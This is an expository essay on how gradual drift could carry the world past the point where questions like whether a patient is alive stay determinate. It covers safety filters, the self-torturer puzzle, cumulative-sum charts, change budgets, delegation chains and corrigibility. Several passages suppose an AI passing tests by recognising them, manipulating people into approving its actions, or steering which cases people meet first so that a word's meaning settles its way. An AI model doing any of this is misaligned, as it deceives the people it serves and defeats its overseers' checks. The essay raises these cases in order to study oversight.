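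An AI may not need to know the whole viable set if, before each step, it requires a backup plan that would keep the world safe from then on. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind on a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. Two of them check whether the vehicle would stay safe if it switched to its backup plan at once or almost at once, so they reject many states from which it could safely continue for a while and switch later. The third, called gatekeeper, also searches for a later time to switch, so it interferes less. For Ann, a backup plan might be a drug that halts her disease, which would let her surgeons stop after any operation without letting her die.

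*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists other things a filter needs in practice, including up-to-date estimates of the current state with justified limits on their error, corrections the system can carry out, and enough time to detect a problem and respond. Time could be the hardest of these for a society to provide. If a new definition takes as long to settle as the definition of brain death did, a warning two years before the last chance to act might be useless.

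The guarantee also depends on the stated limits on what others will do. Suppose the designers assume that no push exceeds 1, but pushes can reach 2 from position 4 on. Their viable-set check will let the AI stop at 5, and the next push may take it to 7. They could assume stronger pushes, but if they assume pushes of 2 everywhere, the viable set is empty and the check permits nothing. Engineers can measure the strongest gust of wind a car must allow for, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the most disruptive technology of the next fifty years.

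Researchers have nevertheless applied the theory to questions about whole societies. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses it to sort a model's states by how secure they are and how much management it takes to stay in a desirable region. This distinction is useful for a careful AI too, because one viable state can depend much more than another on the AI never breaking down. When the world can push by 1, positions 0 to 6 are all viable, but only because the AI keeps pushing back. At 3 it could miss three rounds and still recover, while at 6 it can't miss any.

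When a system is about to leave its permitted region, Aubin suggests either controlling it differently or enlarging the region. For the AI on the line, controlling it differently might mean an agreement that weakens the pushes, since moving down by 1 is no longer enough. People could enlarge the region by deciding in advance what their words will mean at positions 7 and 8, as legislatures did when they defined brain death. Questions would then have determinate answers in more states, although they might not be quite the questions people originally cared about.

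The line leaves out the car's speed, which the description of the car includes. Two cities might have the same number of brain devices, but in one the number has been steady for ten years and in the other it doubled last year. The second city will probably face a stronger push. A check based only on the number of devices would treat the two cities alike. Its designers could add the rate of growth to their description of the state, and then perhaps the rate over the last ten years, but by then the check would have a memory of earlier years.

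## Do rules about the whole path work better?

A rule about the whole path compares the present with the beginning as well as with the previous step. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, shows why someone might need such a rule. He imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the man may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, but he can between distant ones. He may try out any setting before he decides, so he knows how the higher settings feel. At 1,000 he will have $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

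His preferences form a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, because each turn makes him richer and he feels no worse. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. If he always takes whichever of the two available settings he prefers, he ends up in agony, although he has made no mistake about the facts and nobody has deceived him. He never gets to choose between 0 and 1,000, the comparison he cares about most, because at 999 he can only stay there or move to 1,000.

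Quinn adds in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* that most of us are like this man in some way, since we like to eat but also care how we look. Ann's surgeons are like him too, since each device helps her and they can't put the old tissue back.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* compares the self-torturer with an amnesiac who gets the same offers. The amnesiac forgets each turn of the dial, thinks an accidental injury causes his pain, and expects no further offers. It seems reasonable for him to accept every time, even though he ends up in the same agony. It does not seem reasonable for the self-torturer to do so, because he remembers the earlier turns and knows more offers are coming. An AI that checks only one step at a time is in the amnesiac's position, because the check leaves out the steps before and after.

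### Keeping to a plan

Quinn argues that the man should pick a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings at wide intervals, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. In an example from *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015), the man clearly prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but clearly prefers some lower setting to 350, so he should plan to stop at 300. When he gets there he will want to go on to 301, but he knew that when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to change his mind.

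The philosopher Michael Bratman supports plans for a different reason. He thinks that if the man abandons his first stopping point, he has little reason to expect to keep to a later one, so he should expect to end up at 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person could plan to stop at 25, decide to go one further, and stop at 26. He would have more money and feel no different, and it is hard to say what he did wrong.

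White objects that plans explain too little. A man who drifts to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White therefore proposes that the man act as if he had planned from the start. He may turn the dial only if that turn could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset. The baseline then stays at 0 instead of moving with each new setting.

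White's version seems better for overseeing an AI, since it also covers developers who never thought about where to stop. But it applies only if someone could have foreseen the later choices well enough to plan for them and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly. The self-torturer knows all thousand settings in advance, whereas the people who started using ventilators in the 1950s could not have made a plan about hormones in brain-dead patients.

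### Does some single step do the harm?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the argument, the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Since he describes settings 0 and 1,000 differently, the frequencies must change somewhere between neighboring settings. That is evidence that some settings hurt slightly more than the ones before them, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000.

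A difference of 0.3 percentage points is real but almost impossible to notice. He would have to try each setting about 33,000 times before the difference was as large as two standard errors. If the frequency kept rising at the same rate, about 12 trials of each setting would be enough to tell apart two settings a hundred steps apart.

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept part of this. They prove that neighboring settings can't all be indistinguishable in every way. If neighbors always feel the same, and any setting that feels the same as one also feels the same as the other, then 2 must feel the same as 0, because it feels the same as 1. Repeating the argument makes 1,000 feel the same as 0, which is false. So some neighbors must differ in a way that people can notice only by comparing them with a more distant setting.

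They still reject the solution, partly because of the case of smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small chance of starting a cancer, whatever the smoker has done before. The thousandth cigarette is then the same gamble as the first, so there is no tipping point. Under standard decision theory, someone with stable preferences should either smoke every time or never, but it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

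Their other objection concerns Barry, whose bad back hurts as much as the dial setting at which the self-torturer would have stopped. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he may accept. But if the self-torturer's mistake lay in one particular turn of the dial, Barry would be making a mistake too, because he is accepting the same trade on its own.

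### Stopping without a best place to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution concerns *vague projects*, such as writing a book, which people complete over time and not at any exact moment. Reading one more newspaper article before getting back to work will never stop a writer from finishing, but she won't finish if she always reads one more. The project requires her to work often enough. It also permits her to work on a given afternoon, even if she would rather read the paper and one afternoon makes no difference.

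The self-torturer has two projects: making money and the vague one of living a fairly pain-free life. Together they require him to stop at an acceptable setting, and any acceptable setting will do. None is best, and the next one always looks better. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his course of action as a whole is irrational, though perhaps no single turn of the dial was.

White thinks this leaves out when someone may use the permission. For example, an author whose office is near a leaking nuclear plant should go home and write there, even though working at her office desk is the kind of thing that gets a book finished. *Do we have Vague Projects?*, a 2016 blog post, questions whether such projects exist. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so less pain is always better, and that we are not trying to reach a vague level of comfort.

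Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the puzzle is a sorites in which somebody has to act. His simplest case is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to mark his way. If a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and each stone takes half an hour, a shepherd with ten hours of daylight should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. If nobody can say exactly how many stones make a cairn, he may think that one stone fewer never matters, and so never begin. But that thought is a tolerance principle and must be false somewhere, so ordinary decision theory never implied that he should keep watching television.

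Elson treats the self-torturer in the same way. In his precise version of the case, each setting *n* gives the man a net benefit of about

5*n* − 1.333ⁿ,

where the first term is the value of the money and the second is the cost of the pain. The total is about 31.7 at setting 9, 32.3 at setting 10 and 31.4 at setting 11, so he should stop at 10. Real preferences are vaguer, so the peak becomes a borderline zone. On Elson's view, the man should stop anywhere in that zone, because every setting outside it is clearly worse than some setting inside. Elson leaves one problem open: if the man truly can't feel the difference, it is hard to see what he gains by refusing $10,000.

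An auditor checking an AI's work has to examine the whole course of action, whichever side of this dispute is right. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, she could find nothing wrong with any single action even though the course as a whole was unreasonable. If Elson is right, at least one action was a mistake, but she may be unable to say which.

Elson's advice about where to stop does not apply to Ann, though. The self-torturer wants the best trade between pain and money, which lies in a borderline zone. Ann's surgeons want to avoid the zone where it is unclear whether she is alive, so they should stop well before it.

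### Gandhi and the pills

The self-torturer wants the same things at 900 as he did at 0, but Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes someone whose wishes change along the way. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might accept the same amount to take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

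Suppose Gandhi is content to become 5% less reluctant, but no more. He takes five pills. When someone offers him a sixth, he has 95% of his original reluctance and cares a little less about pacifism, so he is content to lose another 5%. If he keeps reasoning like this, he will have no reluctance left after a hundred pills.

Alexander considers the first pill close to free money and suggests that Gandhi could swear at the start to take exactly five. If he doubts his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a point that people settle on because it stands out.

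The fence's position is arbitrary, since four pills or six would have been nearly as good. The fence is valuable because Gandhi chose it early and arranged for a friend to destroy his possessions if he crossed it. This also answers Tenenbaum and Raffman's case of the man who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26. He did nothing irrational if he really would stop at 26. But Gandhi's friend can't know whether the sixth pill will be the last, and someone overseeing an AI can't know whether its first step past a limit will be the last.

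Some arbitrary points are easier to defend than others. In Alexander's second example, he means to stop playing a computer game at midnight. If he compares stopping at midnight with stopping at 12:10, he will always prefer ten more minutes. If he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or giving up the only limit he is likely to respect, he may turn off the computer. At 12:01 he has no equally good limit ahead of him, though finishing the current turn might do. Tenenbaum and Raffman mention Duncan MacIntosh's proposal to pick a stopping point at random from a safe range. That would work for one determined person, but other people would have little reason to prefer a number such as 287 to 288.

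### Adding up small deviations

A limit helps only if someone notices when the world has reached it. Factories have a similar problem. The amount a machine puts in each bottle varies slightly, and its operators need to know when the average has moved. The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the target.

A cumulative-sum chart remembers earlier readings. Let *y*ᵢ be the number of standard deviations by which reading *i* exceeds the target. The chart keeps a running total

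*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*),

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up. A second total does the same for readings below the target. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of readings before an alarm when *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5:

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | One reading at a time | Cumulative sum |
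|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The simple chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so engineers often use both. They can also make the cumulative chart more sensitive just after they have tried to fix a problem, by starting its total at 2.5 instead of 0. It then takes about 6 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, and the average time between false alarms falls only to 430 readings. An overseer who has just investigated a warning about an AI, and thinks she has dealt with it, might sensibly do the same.

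These figures are for sudden shifts. A slow drift is harder to catch because it begins below the allowance. If the average rises by 0.01 standard deviations with each reading and there is no random variation, the total stays at zero for the first 50 readings, until the average has risen by 0.5, and passes 5 only at the 82nd. By then the average has risen by 0.82, and a sudden jump of that size would have set off the alarm after 16 readings. Random variation changes the timing, but the slow drift still takes longer to detect.

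Cumulative charts are still a standard tool for detecting gradual drift. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to a statistics program, recommends them for gradual drift without sudden shifts, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual change as their main use. The operator has to choose what size of shift to catch, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half that size. With a smaller allowance, the chart catches smaller shifts but detects large ones more slowly.

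The target also has to stay fixed. If the operators kept resetting it to the average of the last ten readings, there would be nothing to add up. People who judge the weather by the last few years barely notice a steady warming for the same reason.

### A budget for change

A chart can show that Ann's memory or temperament has changed, but not that the question of whether she is alive has stopped having a determinate answer. If her hospital wants to use such measurements to prevent that, it needs to decide in advance how much change is acceptable.

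One method is to compare every new state with the starting state. Write *d*(*x*, *y*) for the amount of difference between two states, such as the number of brain parts that differ. The hospital permits an operation only if *d*(*x*₀, *x*ₙ) would be at most *B*. Another method is to add up the changes as they happen and stop when the total reaches a budget *B*. For any ordinary measure of distance,

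*d*(*x*₀, *x*ₙ) ≤ *d*(*x*₀, *x*₁) + *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) + … + *d*(*x*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ) ≤ *B*.

So if every state within a distance *B* of the start lies in the determinate region, both rules keep the world in that region. Unlike a limit on the size of each step, they can't be evaded by taking smaller steps. A budget of ten parts allows ten operations on whole parts or a hundred on tenths of a part, and Ann keeps the same amount of her own brain either way.

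The comparison with the start allows for changes that cancel out. If doctors give Ann a drug that alters her mood and then withdraw it, she may be back where she began, but both changes still count against the budget. The comparison is also less sensitive to small errors. If the hospital rounds each change to the nearest tenth of a part, surgeons who replace a hundredth at a time will add nothing to the total, but one comparison with the first scan will show the accumulated change. A budget is more useful when the first state is poorly recorded or the AI's actions are easier to count than their effects.

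Enforcing a limit of ten devices requires no memory as long as anyone can open Ann's records and count the devices. Memory matters when the present state doesn't reveal its history, as with a diamond whose atoms someone has replaced with identical ones.

Budgets can also limit risk. The chance that at least one of several harms occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each cigarette has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a cancer, a smoker who will accept a total risk of 1% may smoke 100 and must then quit, even though the last cigarette is no worse than the first. An AI that might occasionally take the world out of the determinate region by mistake could work within a similar risk budget.

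But a budget that renews every year only slows the drift, as any yearly limit on devices does. The hospital could start a new budget once people had settled what "alive" means for patients with ten devices, but not simply because a year had passed.

### Where to put the line

Comparing distant cases, as Quinn suggests for the dial, helps place a line well inside the determinate region. If Ann's family compare only weeks 0, 10, 20 and 30, they may easily agree that week 10 is clear and week 30 is not, and the hospital can then stop at ten devices.

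Stopping early gives up some benefit, as Elson's formula can illustrate. Stopping at 5 instead of 10 gives the self-torturer a net benefit of 20.8, about a third less than the best he could do. Stopping at 15 leaves him with only 0.4. When harm accelerates like this and someone is unsure where the best point lies, a margin on the early side is well worth having. An early margin is harder to recommend to Ann, because her disease keeps destroying her brain while the surgeons wait, and whether she lives may depend on where the line is drawn.

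That kind of harm creates pressure to move the line. When a patient with ten devices asks for an eleventh, she can truthfully say that it will make no noticeable difference. Refusing her harms a particular person and her family, while the benefit of keeping the line is spread over years. The 14-day limit on embryo research was easy to keep while no laboratory could reach it. Quinn's approach allows people to change a plan if they learn something they hadn't foreseen, which nearly always happens in medicine. The hospital could require that any new limit take effect only after several years, so that nobody could raise it for a patient already waiting.

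People can sometimes move a line without abandoning it. Alexander notes that several European countries have long banned Holocaust denial without people worrying that other speech will lose its protection. An exception can become a new established limit if it is clear and people expect it to hold.

### What the line leaves out

Surgeons who have used up a budget for devices will have a reason to try methods that it doesn't count, such as drugs that change Ann's temperament or a computer that stores her memories. Separate limits for each feature help, but Ann as a whole could change a great deal without exceeding any of them. If ten independent features each move by one unit, the usual formula for distance puts her √10, or about 3.2, units from where she started.

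Measuring more features leads to more false alarms. With one reading a week, a single cumulative chart gives a false alarm about every nine years. A thousand such charts would give about two a week, and a busy hospital might stop investigating them. Raising the limit *h* would make false alarms rarer, but real drift would take longer to detect.

Some changes come from people who never agreed to the limit. If ten clinics each allow ten devices per patient and count only their own, Ann can get a hundred by visiting all of them. The limit has to apply to her total across all clinics. For technologies that affect everyone, the careful developers would have to share one limit and leave room under it for whatever the others do.

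Alexander's last example shows how a limit can survive among people who disagree. In an imaginary country, 51 small religions each have 1% of the population, and the other 49% are atheists who want to ban them all. The religions have a majority if they defend one another. But each dislikes some of the others, and may not object when the government bans the Taoists, then the Sikhs, then the Jains. The remaining religions then have only 48% and can no longer outvote the atheists. Hospitals, churches and patients' groups may never agree on what makes Ann alive, but they could still agree to defend a limit of ten devices. Each group would then have to oppose exceptions for the others, even ones it thought harmless.

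## What if the people who judge each step are changed by it?

A limit of ten devices lasts only as long as people want to keep it. Suppose Ann's hospital adopts the limit and asks a committee of twelve to review it every year. Ten years later, six of the members have devices in their heads and think the limit is far too strict. They may have learned something about living with devices that the first committee couldn't have known, or the devices may have changed what they care about. Someone reading the minutes of their meetings probably couldn't tell which had happened.

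Christiano and colleagues want people to leave the hardest questions to their future selves, so they can't avoid this problem by keeping the judges unchanged. They also describe how an AI could use those future selves' judgments today.

### Choosing whom to trust tomorrow

An honest AI can tell Ann's niece Beth whether she will be fed and unhurt tomorrow. But such answers don't tell her which action leads to the best world in a thousand years. That may depend on ideas nobody has had yet, for instance about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask her whom she would trust to make the next round of judgments, which is an easier question. This starts a *delegation chain*, a sequence of people in which each chooses the next, often a later version of themselves.

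The AI is considering many actions, and each leads to a slightly different Beth tomorrow. In one future it has locked her front door, and in another she has missed a meal. Beth asks the AI what happened to each of these future Beths and picks the one she would most like to put in charge, H₁. Then H₁ picks H₂ from the same futures, and so on. None of these future Beths exists yet, so the AI has to predict what each would choose. After a great many rounds, it takes the action it predicts the last Beth in the chain would like best.

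Beth will usually pick the version of herself a day older, because she trusts people very like her. She may pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Each choice depends on what happens in about a day, so clear questions are enough to settle it. People at the far end of the chain have had time to grow wiser and can judge the far future for her.

In a realistic version, the AI can't guarantee how tomorrow will turn out, so each person would have to choose among probability distributions over successors. A later Beth may also find herself without dinner and wish that the AI had acted differently last week. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to learn from such wishes, but say this makes the scheme much more complicated.

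The AI does not need to predict the last person's opinions in detail, because whatever she wants, she will probably be glad that people stayed safe and kept enough resources to act on her conclusions. For a long time the AI can do roughly the same things whichever way the chain goes, so a mistake at the thousandth link does little harm until the AI starts to spend those resources.

Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each link could send the whole process off course, but they reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. What we do today affects who we are tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to be wise at seventy relies on thousands of small handovers from one self to the next. Beth can be as cautious about changing herself as she would have been without an AI.

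This is a reasonable defense, but ordinary life corrects some errors in ways that the chain may not. Beth has friends who stay the same when she changes, and children who don't simply adopt her opinions. If she stops looking after herself, she gets hungry or ill. An AI that kept everyone comfortable in the same new conditions would remove some of these corrections. An ordinary life also ends after about 29,000 daily handovers, while a chain meant to judge the far future could have many more.

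### When most futures agree on the wrong answer

Some changes would look harmless at every link, including the advertisement that leaves its viewer devoted to paperclips five years later. The guard that Christiano and colleagues propose amounts to averaging Beth's conclusions over all the futures that looked equally good to her beforehand. If she would give a world full of paperclips a value of 1 after one of 1,000 advertisements and −1 after each of the others, the average is

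(1 − 999)/1,000 = −0.998,

so the AI should not make the paperclips.

The bad atmosphere defeats this guard. Suppose Beth would accept any of 1,000 slightly different atmospheres, but 980 of them slowly derange people and only 20, including ours, do not. If the deranged people come to want a world in which nobody ever learns anything new, and the others think this would be dreadful, the average is

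(980 − 20)/1,000 = 0.96,

and the guard favors the deranged verdict. The numbers alone don't show whether a minority is small because it took careful manipulation to produce it or because clear thinking needs unusual air.

The result is less bad if each atmosphere deranges people in a different way. If the 980 verdicts are 1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel out, so their average is close to zero and could have either sign. The guard fails badly when the damage pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, for example by making them easier to satisfy.

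As another precaution, Christiano and colleagues propose that the person who evaluates a future should not be one of the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. This doesn't help with the atmosphere, because the evaluator also comes from some possible future and has been breathing the air there.

Gradual drift is hardest to stop in a case like this one, which can happen without anyone lying or meaning harm. The AI could honestly report every change in the air. Each day's Beth would judge the next day's Beth fit to take over, and would be right that the two hardly differ. Comparing the latest Beth with the first would reveal the change, but somebody has to make that comparison and care about the result. Gandhi could rely on his friend to enforce a limit because the friend took no pills. Here everybody breathes the air, so people who read their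 own earlier opinions might just find them quaint.

Christiano and colleagues' preference for familiar conditions can override the average here by giving more weight to the verdict reached in the most familiar air. That seems right for air but is harder to apply to brain devices, because no human is adapted to any of them and Ann's disease means she can't simply go on as before.

### How errors accumulate

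How far a chain of judges deviates depends on the size of each error, but even more on what happens to the errors afterwards. Let *d*ₙ be the distance between the *n*th judge's standards and the standards people would have reached by then without mistakes, measured in units of the typical error at one link. Under this definition, learning something true does not count as deviation.

If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, many of them cancel out. Their variances add, so the typical deviation after *n* links is √*n*. After 10,000 links, or about 27 years at one a day, it is 100.

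A constant bias accumulates instead of canceling out. If every link adds *b* in the same direction, the total after *n* links is *bn*. If *b* is 1, the total is 10,000 after 10,000 links. Even a bias of 0.01, far too small to detect in any one day's choices, would reach 100 by then and outgrow the random errors after that.

Things go much better if something removes part of the existing deviation at every link. Say each judge keeps 90% of the last one's deviation and adds a new random error *e*ₙ:

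*d*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*d*ₙ + *e*ₙ.

The variance *v* stops growing when *v* = 0.81*v* + 1. This gives *v* ≈ 5.26 and a typical deviation of about 2.3, however long the chain becomes. Much weaker correction also works, as the deviations after 10,000 links show:

| Deviation kept at each link | Typical result of random errors | Result of a bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 22 | 10 |
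| 99% | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.1 |

So the links don't have to be nearly perfect as long as something steadily pulls the judges back. Checking that each judge is close to the previous one doesn't do this, because the previous judge already has errors.

### A ravine or a balance beam

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, suggested that AI systems could counteract the drift. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct it, and stay informed and in control. Even if such an AI has a slightly distorted idea of what its overseer wants, it can still tell that she would like it to have a more accurate one, so it will try to remove the distortion when it helps design its successor. An AI that pursued its own slightly wrong values would pass them on.

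Christiano concludes that corrigible systems have a broad *basin of attraction*, a region from which they tend to move towards the same acceptable place. He compares them to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where they could fall off at any moment. When people combine AI systems into more powerful ones, the values of the whole may drift, but he expects the system to keep correcting this unless the drift becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility. He warns that this picture is simplified, because some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous. Designers therefore have to find systems whose likely errors would not take them out of the basin.

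In a long chain of judges, the range of deviations that can be corrected makes a great difference. Suppose each judge keeps 90% of the previous judge's deviation, but only while the deviation is below 10, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that the deviation passes 10 within the first 10,000 judges is at most about 13%. Within a million judges, the deviation is nearly certain to pass 10. If the correction worked up to 15, the chance of passing 15 within a million judges would be less than one in ten thousand.

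### Who corrects the overseer?

Christiano's argument gives the AI a reason to move towards its overseer's wishes, but in a delegation chain those wishes are changing too. An AI that always stays within 2.3 of Beth's wishes will follow her to a deviation of 100. Assuming that people can be wrong about their own values, Dai (2022) objects in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that an overseer and her AI together form an agent whose values may be a distorted version of her true ones. She might give too much weight to a current ideology, prefer advisers who agree with her, or be careless when using new technology to change her own mind. To recover from this, the pair would also need a basin of attraction around human values. But such a basin would also allow recovery from mistakes in other approaches, such as teaching an AI human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some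 of its advantage.

One person who replied to Dai guessed that such a basin exists for people who are careful enough, though it may be thick in some directions and very thin in others. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of reasoning than about particular moral questions. A process that keeps looking for mistakes in its own reasoning could therefore remove mistakes faster than it adds them. A process that instead builds each system from its current best guess would take a random walk, like the judges whose errors grow with √*n*. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough when, by his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on such questions.

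Another commenter asked whether steps that each seem good to people at the time could lead to something obviously terrible to us. People with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains, for example, would have no complaints. To decide whose opinion should count, the commenter proposed distrusting people if a change to their minds has badly damaged their ability to survive as hunter-gatherers. The people with electrodes would fail this test because they wouldn't try to avoid predators. The test has the advantage of not changing with the times, but Ann would also fail it if her devices needed regular visits to a hospital, however clearly she thought. The commenter wanted to use it only as an occasional tie-breaker, which seems wise.

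People also have to notice an error before they can correct it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) imagines a shipbuilder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. He quickly finds and fixes leaks and drag. But he learns little there about how the ship would handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so for that he needs a theory of what storms do to ships. The essay argues that developers who improve AI by trial and error will likewise fix the faults they can see, but the remaining faults would appear only after the AI had carried out large projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Going through these changes slowly would help little, because an AI capable of doing research could recognize the tests and pass them.

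The same problem can arise in the chain of judges. Suppose their standards drift in two ways, one that people notice and one that nobody does, with errors of the same size in each. If people remove 10% of the visible drift at every link, it stays near 2.3 while the hidden drift grows to 100, so anyone monitoring the judges would report that their standards were stable.

According to the essay, this path to safe AI is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining ways a design could pass every test and still go wrong, and the essay notes that this can exaggerate the danger. Human judges may be slightly better off, since people have lived through great changes before and left records of them.

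Sometimes the measure people use to detect errors also changes. *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) describes the 1992 collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland. Careful surveys were expensive, so scientists relied mainly on how much commercial boats caught for a given amount of fishing effort. They assumed the relationships in their models would stay the same, but those relationships changed, and the cod population fell to less than 1% of its original size.

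Kummerfeld and Danks prove that no method of inquiry can be both consistent and diligent, two properties that scientists would like to combine. A consistent method reaches the truth, given enough evidence, if the truth stays the same, and a diligent method keeps its errors within bounds if the truth changes. For example, suppose Beth gets one noisy reading a day of some quantity. If she averages all her readings, her typical error after 1,000 days is about 3% of the error in a single reading, but if the quantity then jumps, she will need another 1,000 days to get halfway to the new value. If she instead moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reading, she gets halfway in a week, but her typical error never falls below about 23% of the error in a single reading. Similarly, a committee that stays alert to changes in what it is judging may never be quite sure of its verdicts.

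*Legitimate Deliberation* (Demski, 2025) proposes looking at how people reached a judgment before deciding whether to trust it. We already do this with our later selves. Nobody would rely on herself a year from now to remember yesterday's lunch, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. An AI that trusted all its future beliefs would do today whatever people were later going to approve of, and might manipulate them into approving. Demski wants an AI to trust only feedback that arises legitimately, and to help people keep the world within an "envelope of legitimacy", where their feedback will remain trustworthy. This envelope resembles the viable set, with the judges included in the description of the world.

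Demski's proposal suits the atmosphere case, because the AI could discount a verdict from people in bad air without examining the verdict itself. But someone still has to know which air is bad. Demski suspects that legitimacy is too complicated to define in advance, so AIs and people would have to learn more about it as they went along. He therefore needs his own basin argument, in which roughly legitimate judges tend to become more legitimate. He grants that missing even a few kinds of manipulation could easily be catastrophic. A commenter doubts that such a basin exists, because people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and people with slightly different starting points may end up rejecting one another's conclusions.

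### What a word meant all along

The last person in the chain will answer questions in her own language, in which "alive" may apply to different things than it does in Beth's. The philosopher Mark Wilson invented a case in 1982 that shows how this can happen without anyone noticing. In it, druids live on an island where all the flying things are birds. In Jackman's version (*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, 1999), their use of the word "ave" doesn't settle whether it means "bird" or "flying thing". They believe that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly.

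Then an aircraft arrives. If a druid named Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some flying things are not aves. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* gives a version in which he may find it after a crash, take it for a house, and decide that houses need not be made of wood. In each case, he believes he is using his words as he always has.

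Jackman thinks Edwin is right each time. On his view, what we mean now depends partly on how people later use our words, because a language is a practice that extends through time. In a real example he gives, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one, in what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and gradually merge into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi earlier, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was right as things turned out, but would have been wrong if the name had come to cover the whole species, because the zebras in Zimbabwe have no stripes on their feet.

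This does not require the future to act on the past. A 1995 prediction that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996 was also true because of a later event. Later speakers also can't give a word any meaning they like. Their usage has to preserve enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications that went with the word, and no rival usage may preserve significantly more. Otherwise they have changed the meaning, as happened with "gay", which used to mean cheerful.

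Many philosophers find the view hard to accept. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues that Edwin could have meant the same thing all along only if he already had a belief about aves that allowed for events he couldn't foresee, and that nobody has explained how this is possible. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman replies to a more general doubt by pointing out that we treat past speakers as having meant something more definite than their usage up to then could fix. If we are right to do so, he argues, either later use helps fix what they meant or meaning does not ultimately rest on use. He finds the first option more promising.

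As with the aircraft, people's judgments about brain devices could depend on how they first encounter them. They might first meet patients like Ann, who come home and thank their surgeons. They would then probably call these patients alive and conclude that living brain tissue was never essential. Or they might first hear that criminals had fitted a dead man's body with devices so that it could walk into a bank and withdraw his savings. They would then probably conclude that someone whose brain consists of devices is dead. Each community would believe it had kept the old meaning of "alive". If Jackman is right, both could be correct, and "Is Ann alive in week 50?" would have different answers in the two futures, even though week 50 is the same in both.

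Once usage had settled, people looking back would see no drift, because they would think that the question about week 50 had always had an answer and that the world had never left the determinate region. An AI that could choose which cases people met first could also choose the answer, without saying anything false. It might even tell Ann's family truthfully that she was alive, on the grounds that people would later use "alive" that way, and then make sure that they did.

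Jackman's idea of a *settled* meaning suggests a safeguard. What a word applies to is settled at a given moment if it is the same in every history that could follow. An AI could count a question as clear only if its answer would be the same however people's usage developed within Jackman's limits. This resembles the supervaluationist rule, with possible futures in place of possible exact meanings. It would be clear that Ann is alive in week 5, but no longer clear in week 50. If determinism is true, only one future is possible and every meaning is already settled, so the AI would instead have to consider all the futures it couldn't rule out.

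### Values that depend on the route

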